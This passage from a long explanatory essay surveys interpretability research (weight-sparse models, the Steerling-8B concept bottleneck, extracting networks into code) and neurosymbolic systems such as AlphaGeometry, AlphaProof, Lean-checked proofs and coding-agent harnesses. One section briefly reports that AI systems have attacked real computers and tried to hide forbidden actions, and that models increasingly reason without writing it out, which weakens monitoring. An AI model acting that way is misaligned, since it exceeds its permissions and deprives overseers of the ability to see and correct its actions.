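Larger sparse models offered a better compromise between loss and circuit size, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and doubt that such models will ever reach frontier performance. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 (2020) and looking for the same mechanisms in ordinary networks. In a preliminary test, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with simple maps between their layers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and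 mapped the change to the ordinary model, that model assigned a much higher probability to a single quotation mark.

### What a single weight does

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether one short description could cover a weight's effects on all kinds of text. The researchers set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to describe where those changes occurred.

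The best function then had to pass a test on new text. Restoring the weight only where the function applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. The function could apply to at most half of all positions, which ruled out descriptions such as "everywhere". One weight passed with the description "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

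By the strictest version of this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model and 9.6% of those in Drori's sparse model had a reliable description. The figures were 1.5% for an ordinary model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, another ordinary model. Sparse training therefore made individual weights much more readable, but most nonzero weights still had no description that passed.

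Some of those weights may have a simple role that the functions could not express. The functions worked best on individual tokens and their neighbours, and could not test, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. Even a successful description shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

### Steerling-8B and its 33,000 concepts

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs left most of the network unchanged and made only its end readable. Their Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion weights and a concept bottleneck, a layer that sends the network's prediction through named concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottlenecks for image classifiers in 2020. For example, a bird classifier might first predict wing colour and beak shape, then use only those predictions to name the species.

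A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier, and no suitable list existed. Guide Labs built one with a program called Atlas. It extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into about 33,000 concepts. An annotation model then labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with these concepts, passage by passage. Steerling-8B trained both to predict the labels and to fill in missing tokens. (It is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore tokens hidden at random.)

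The bottleneck sits between the transformer and the output layer. In outline, the score for a token y is

score(y) = Σ cᵢ (eᵢ · W_y) + u · W_y + r · W_y

Here cᵢ is the strength of concept i, eᵢ is its direction, and W_y holds the output weights for the token. The term u collects concepts the model learned without labels, and r is the remainder. Suppose "trees" adds 2.0 to the score for "elm", "botany" adds 1.1, the unlabelled concepts add 0.6 and the remainder adds 0.3, for a total of 4.0. Turning off "trees" lowers the score to 2.0, which makes "elm" about 7.4 times less probable relative to any word the concept does not affect.

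Steerling-8B's concept layer holds only 4% of its weights, and the rest of the network keeps the dense matrices that chips handle well. On average, the model scored within about 10% of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison does not isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because a model without them would also have scored lower with so little training.

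The better evidence comes from smaller models that Madsen and colleagues trained with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. They report that the layer shifted the scaling exponents by a small, fixed offset, and that the loss in performance did not grow with scale. As the models grew, they also predicted the concept labels more accurately and relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder.

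If a concept layer adds a fixed amount to the loss, making up for it takes a larger multiple of the original computation as models scale up. With the constants of the earlier scaling law, offsetting an increase of 0.05 would take about 2.7 times the computation at 1.2 × 10^22 operations and about 12 times at 1.2 × 10^24, because further reductions in loss become harder to achieve. The largest models also lie well outside the tested range. Steerling-8B trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule takes about 6.5 × 10^22 operations, while a model at 10^26 would use about 1,500 times as many.

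### What the concepts leave out

The transformer beneath the bottleneck is as opaque as any other. If Steerling-8B writes that a contract is void, its concepts may show that "contract law" and "invalidity" raised the score for "void", but they do not show how the network got from the contract's clauses to "invalidity", which is the step a lawyer would want to check. Similarly, the leaf system does not show how it got from the pixels to the 0.7 for "rough".

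The labels may also be misleading. Training rewards the network when its concepts agree with an automated annotator, so a concept can look right without being the cause a reader takes it for. Because the scores add up exactly, a user can be sure that turning off "contract law" removes a particular contribution, but the concept may carry more information than its name suggests. For example, the difference between a strength of 0.71 and 0.72 could give the output layer information about the sentence's length that a reader could not get from the label. As with reasoning shortcuts, correct outputs do not prove that the concepts mean what their labels say.

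For the same reason, the improvement with scale is weaker evidence than it seems. The models were trained to predict the labels, and larger networks usually get better at whatever they are trained on. Guide Labs, which sells interpretable models, also designed the method, chose the measures of interpretability and ran the tests.

### Different depths, different prices

Gao and colleagues found that building in interpretability took 100 to 1,000 times the computation, while Madsen and colleagues found only a small penalty. These results are compatible because the models make different amounts of their computation readable.

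| Approach | What a person can follow | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the neurons of an ordinary network | What most neurons do, but not how hundreds of thousands combine | No change to training |
| Steerling-8B | Which concepts raised the score for a word, but not why they were active | A small offset, by Guide Labs' account |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Every calculation behind a few simple behaviours | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

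A concept bottleneck reduces performance only slightly because it constrains one point near the end of the network. The billions of weights before it can still combine information in whatever way lowers the loss. Weight sparsity constrains every matrix, which limits how the network computes and leaves most of the chip's speed unused.

Some changes partly improve interpretability with almost no loss of performance. In 2022 Anthropic researchers changed the function that each neuron applies to its input. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly suggest a meaning rose from 35% to 60%, and the model performed about as well as before. However, the change may have made the remaining concepts even harder to find. Cammarata reports that changes meant only to help deep image networks learn also made nearly all the neurons in their last layer readable.

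### Turning networks into code

The most ambitious approach replaces a trained network with an ordinary program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the 1990s, when researchers extracted finite automata from recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. A finite automaton does the same, but its states come from a short, explicit list.

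Suppose a recurrent network has learned to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Its internal state consists of many decimal numbers, but the states it reaches fall into two clusters. A 0 leaves the network in the same cluster, and a 1 moves it to the other. A researcher who records these moves gets a program with two states, "even" and "odd", which also works on strings longer than any in the training data.

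In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues automated a similar process. They trained small recurrent networks on 62 algorithmic tasks, simplified the internal states to whole numbers or bits, and searched for formulas that described each update. This produced correct Python programs for 32 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve when it wrote programs directly. Unlike GPT-4, the method did not draw on code written by people.

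In 2023, Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen restricted a transformer during training so that a simple procedure could translate it into Python afterwards. Their models learned tasks such as sorting short lists, but accuracy dropped on longer inputs.

All these successes involve tasks that people could have programmed themselves. Extraction works when the network's states fall into a few groups, which is unlikely for a network that writes essays. Even if each of 1,000 neurons could only be on or off, there would be 2^1000 possible combinations. A faithful translation might also be too long for anyone to read. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable language models perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

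### Away from complete explanation

Two leading laboratories have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes their team's change from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but now concentrates on work that can help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

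Part of the reason is that investigators urgently need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to hide forbidden actions. The models' written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Researchers have also struggled to produce a full account of a model's mechanisms. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into ordinary text have progressed faster, and Anthropic uses them to help monitor its models as they work. These tools also provide only post-hoc explanations, and Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

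## Current systems that join neural networks to symbolic tools

Several leading systems in mathematics and programming combine an opaque neural network with ordinary symbolic software that proves, tests or rejects the network's answers. People can rely on an answer that passes these checks without knowing how the network found it.

### AlphaGeometry's loop

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, uses a symbolic deduction engine to prove theorems about points, lines and circles. The engine applies rules of the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one" until it reaches the conclusion or finds nothing new. It also turns facts about angles, lengths and ratios into linear equations and solves them to get further facts.

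Take a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal.

1. The engine deduces everything it can from AB = AC and gets stuck.
2. A language model reads the problem and writes one construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine resumes. BD = DC because D is the midpoint, AB = AC is given, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. The two triangles have equal sides, so their angles match.

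If the engine gets stuck again, the model proposes another point. Choosing the point is the hard part, because there are infinitely many candidates and few help.

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained the network without any human proofs, using data from the symbolic engine that also supplies the system's proofs. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on each, and traced every conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs used a point that was not in the theorem's statement, and these points became examples of useful constructions. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed such a point.

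The test consisted of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students.

| System | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Deduction rules alone | 7 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine with heuristics written by people | 18 |
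| AlphaGeometry (full engine with the trained model) | 25 |

An average gold medallist would solve 25.9 problems, by a rough conversion of contest scores. The trained model added 11 problems to those the engine could solve alone, while the human heuristics added 4. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems with a fifth of its training data, or with less than 2% of its search.

### Better symbolic baselines

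Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, replaces geometry with algebra. Suppose the theorem is that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. Put the ends of the diameter at A = (−r, 0) and B = (r, 0), and the third point at C = (x, y). C lies on the circle if

x² + y² − r² = 0,

and AC is perpendicular to BC if

(x + r)(x − r) + y² = 0.

Multiplying out the second equation gives the first, so the theorem is true. An olympiad problem has many more equations. The method divides the conclusion by each assumption in turn and checks whether there is a remainder. The intermediate polynomials can become enormous, and the result is not a proof that a person can follow.

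Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran the method and solved 15, even though their software could not express four of the problems. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds each on a laptop. Together with AlphaGeometry's engine, but without its language model, the method solved 21. Wu's method alone also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve, so combining it with the complete system gave 27.

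Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, used no neural network. They rebuilt the deduction engine to run about 20 times as fast and, by adding points at random, solved 25 problems. Their full system, HAGeo, also looks for points with special properties, such as a midpoint that lies on an existing circle, and solved 28. On a new set of 409 problems, HAGeo solved 64% and AlphaGeometry 43%, though AlphaGeometry ran with a narrower search than in the original experiments.

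The rise from 14 to 25 in the original comparison therefore came at least as much from adding points as from using a network to choose them. Random choices did as well when the engine was fast enough. This is a clear case of a program without a neural network beating a famous one that has one.

AlphaGeometry's successor, AlphaGeometry2, solves all 30 problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) also reports results on every IMO geometry problem since 2000, including those that the first version's language could not express. AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of the full set, compared with 54% for the first version. Part of the gain came from new symbols, which raised the share of problems the system could express from 66% to 88%.

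### AlphaProof and a reward from Lean

Lean, a proof assistant, covers far more of mathematics than a geometry engine. A person using Lean types tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. Suppose the goal is to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". One tactic assumes P and Q. Another splits the goal into "prove Q" and "prove P", and a third closes each part with the matching assumption. The tactics build a complete formal proof, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step.

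Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learns to choose tactics much as AlphaZero learned to choose moves. A network of 3 billion weights takes the remaining goals as input, suggests tactics and estimates how long the rest of the proof will be. A tree search tries the suggestions in Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, set a reward of −1 for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits the goal, only the longer branch counts toward the score. A proof that splits once and then needs three tactics on one side and five on the other scores −(1 + 5) = −6. This scoring favors splitting goals into parts of similar difficulty.

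AlphaProof has to practise on many different theorems, unlike a board-game program, which always starts from the same position. To supply them, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Even a mistranslated problem is useful practice, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it. The main training run used the equivalent of about 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

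At the 2024 olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five students solved. Each solution took two to three days, during which AlphaProof generated variants of the problem and trained on them. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. The combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

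Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics. On past olympiad problems, AlphaProof's best success rates were 76% in number theory and 73% in algebra but only 20% in combinatorics, even though it had a perfect checker in all three subjects.

### Gold medals in ordinary prose

The next year's best systems did not use Lean in the contest. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a version of Google's Gemini read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose within the students' 4.5-hour limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. An experimental OpenAI model solved the same five problems and got the same score (Willison, 2025). In 2026 a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, became the first AI to get a perfect score, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first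 to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

Prose proofs have to be judged, and Nvidia's 2026 entry used language models to do this during the contest, as *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains. Three versions of a model wrote 384 proofs per problem in the first round. Two of the versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were favourable. Otherwise it revised the best attempts and tried again.

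The entry scored 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. The system's own judges and a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards both estimated about 32. The difference came entirely from two problems, where both gave the proofs more credit than the official graders, who awarded one point for each. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. If so, more verdicts from similar models would not help much, whereas Lean would not have accepted a proof with a gap.

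The olympiad results show that a neural network can do difficult mathematics without a symbolic reasoner. But without one, a reader has to check the network's proofs, so how far they can be trusted depends on that reader.

### Research proofs that software has checked

Research mathematics has no graders with a model solution, and AI systems now produce proofs faster than specialists can read them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results from an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company published Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more as it obtained them. This suggests that Lean is often used to check a proof after it has been found, whereas AlphaProof uses Lean to guide the search from the start.

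On 4 December OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space that can be matched point for point with the four-dimensional sphere without tearing can also be matched smoothly, with no creases, so that calculus works the same way on both.

The papers construct such exceptions in two ways. One uses monopoles, which are solutions to equations from physics, and the other uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison helped define. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison reports that there is a Lean proof for the monopole construction but not yet for the lasagna one. Morrison has posted a plan for a Lean version and invited people to use their AI systems to work on it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*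 (2026) adds that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

Lean's kernel is a small program that applies fixed rules, and experts can read it. Nobody has to understand the network, or even the proof, to know that the theorem follows from Lean's axioms.

People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Anyone who forgets this can write a formal statement that looks right but means something else. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore starts by comparing the Lean statement with the standard conjecture and looking for hidden assumptions. This takes much less work than reading the proof, although a reader has to know how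 Lean defines a smooth space.

It also matters which program checks a proof. Duan and colleagues found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs, where a step relied on an unproved assumption that three points lie on a line. AlphaGeometry's engine both wrote and checked the steps. Lean's tactics can also have bugs, but its kernel checks their output separately.

A correct proof can be impossible to follow, because a single tactic may generate thousands of elementary steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers should not dismiss Wu's method just because its proofs are unreadable. They are right if the reader only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but mathematicians usually want more, such as the reason it is true and a technique they can use elsewhere. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major results that AI produces, and there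 would be little need for these if checking a proof were enough to understand it.

This kind of trust requires an exact definition of a correct answer. Lean can check a proof about four-dimensional spheres, but nobody can write an equally exact statement of "this patient has pneumonia" or "this is a fair summary".

### How coding agents work

Programming lies in between, because a computer can run a program but may not be able to check whether it does what the user wanted. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, consists of a language model and a harness. The model reads the task and requests an action, such as searching the files, editing a line or running the tests. The harness carries out the action and returns the output as text, and the model then chooses the next action.

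Tests check less than Lean does. A function that counts the days in February can pass tests for 2023 and 2024 and still be wrong for 2100, which is not a leap year.

A coding agent's loop resembles AlphaGeometry's, except that AlphaGeometry's programmers decided when each part runs. Brandon Colelough of the University of Maryland argued in Scientific American that neurosymbolic AI needs a flexible "conductor" to oversee its parts, and that AlphaGeometry has one only for a narrow subject. In a coding agent, the language model serves as the conductor, which makes the agent more flexible but also means that an opaque network controls when checks run.

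### Does Claude Code succeed because it is neurosymbolic?

Claude Code's source code leaked in the spring of 2026. In April, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the leak proved him right about the need for symbols. He pointed to 3,167 lines of code in print.ts, with 486 branch points and conditions nested 12 levels deep. Marcus considered this classical symbolic AI of a kind that John McCarthy and Herbert Simon would have recognised. He wrote that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling.

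If the symbolic code were the main reason for the agent's success, replacing it should do more damage than replacing the model. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line, makes it possible to compare the two. Its developers also wrote a plain harness, Terminus 2, which gives the model a terminal and little else. These are approximate scores from late 2025:

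| Model | In Claude Code | In Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52% | 58% |

In either harness, the largest model scored roughly twice as high as the smallest. Claude Code never scored higher than the plain harness, and the gap between them was at most about six points. The 486 branches don't explain these scores, though they may make the product safer or more pleasant to use, which the benchmark does not measure.

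Another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, measures how well agents fix real bugs in Python projects. Its developers have run many models in the same harness, which has only about 100 lines of code. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o fixed about 22% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 4.5, released a year later, fixed about 74%.

Removing the tools altogether has a much larger effect. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues at Princeton University gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 tasks of the same kind. The model solved 2.7% when it received some relevant files and had to write the fix in one go. It solved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with commands designed for language models. The results on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed that a harness can matter even more on unfamiliar tasks.

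Marcus is right that a model does far better when it can run code, but a hundred lines of software are enough to give it that ability. The evidence does not support his claim that the symbolic code, rather than a better model, caused the improvement.

A stronger version of his argument concerns the programs that score a model's code during reinforcement learning. Marra and colleagues consider symbolic methods already central to frontier models because the models call solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers while in use, and because the same tools provide supervision during training. Part of the gap between Haiku and Opus, or between GPT-4o and its successors, may therefore come from symbolic software that was used in training but no longer runs when the model answers. Comparisons of finished models cannot separate the effect of this software from the effects of size and data.

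### How wide the label has become

Many programmers would not recognise print.ts as symbolic AI. People who read the leaked code found that the long function mostly handles interruptions, rate limits, logins and plug-ins. Its nested conditions contain hardly any knowledge about how to fix a program, and similar ones are common in banking and airline software. MYCIN's rules, by contrast, recorded what its developers knew about infections, and its inference engine combined them to reach conclusions that nobody had written down.

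Artur d'Avila Garcez, one of the field's founders, counts an agent as neurosymbolic if its network writes a program that the system then runs. He wrote in December 2025 that using a programming language, or having symbols as input and output, does not make a system neurosymbolic. By this standard, Claude Code qualifies because it runs the code it writes, not because of the code that surrounds its network. He also attributes the safety concerns about agents to this feature, since they run code whose consequences nobody has formally worked out.

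Marcus was more cautious in an academic survey he wrote with Belle, which leaves open in a footnote whether adding a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic in the same way as adding a satisfiability solver. A solver searches through combinations that the model never produced, and any solution it finds is guaranteed to satisfy the formula, whereas an interpreter runs whatever code the model wrote, including any mistakes.

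The wider definition also weakens the argument it is supposed to support. Marcus counts any system that calls code as neurosymbolic, which by 2026 includes nearly every major chatbot and all of Claude Code's competitors. Since they all call code, that feature can't explain why one of them does better than the rest.

According to Scientific American, Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. But AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry don't send gradients through their symbolic parts, and neither does abductive learning. AlphaProof's training raises the probability of tactics that led to a proof, and AlphaGeometry's model learns from text produced by its symbolic engine.

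### A planner and a robot arm

Symbolic planning is harder on robots, because the planner depends on a neural network to see and move. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) at Tufts University compared a neurosymbolic system with vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a simulated robot arm had to move a stack of blocks one at a time without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

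In the neurosymbolic system, a symbolic planner worked out the order of the moves and learned controllers carried them out. It was compared with versions of π0, an open model for controlling robots, that had been trained further on the puzzle. With three blocks, the neurosymbolic system succeeded in 95% of trials and the best π0 version in 34%. With four blocks, which neither had seen in training, the figures were 78% and zero. The extra training for π0 used nearly 100 times as much energy as training the neurosymbolic system.

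The puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three blocks and 15 with four. If moves fail independently, a 34% success rate over 7 moves means that about 86% of individual moves succeed. At that rate, π0 would have finished about 10% of the four-block puzzles. It finished none, which suggests it had trouble working out the new sequence as well as handling the blocks.

The task favors the planner about as much as any task could, because the Towers of Hanoi is a textbook planning problem with a few exact rules and the experiment took place in simulation. The energy figures also leave out π0's original training. Including it would make π0's total for this puzzle much higher, but many other tasks can use the same training. Models like π0 are meant for jobs such as folding laundry, where a planner would first need symbols for all the ways a shirt can lie on a table.
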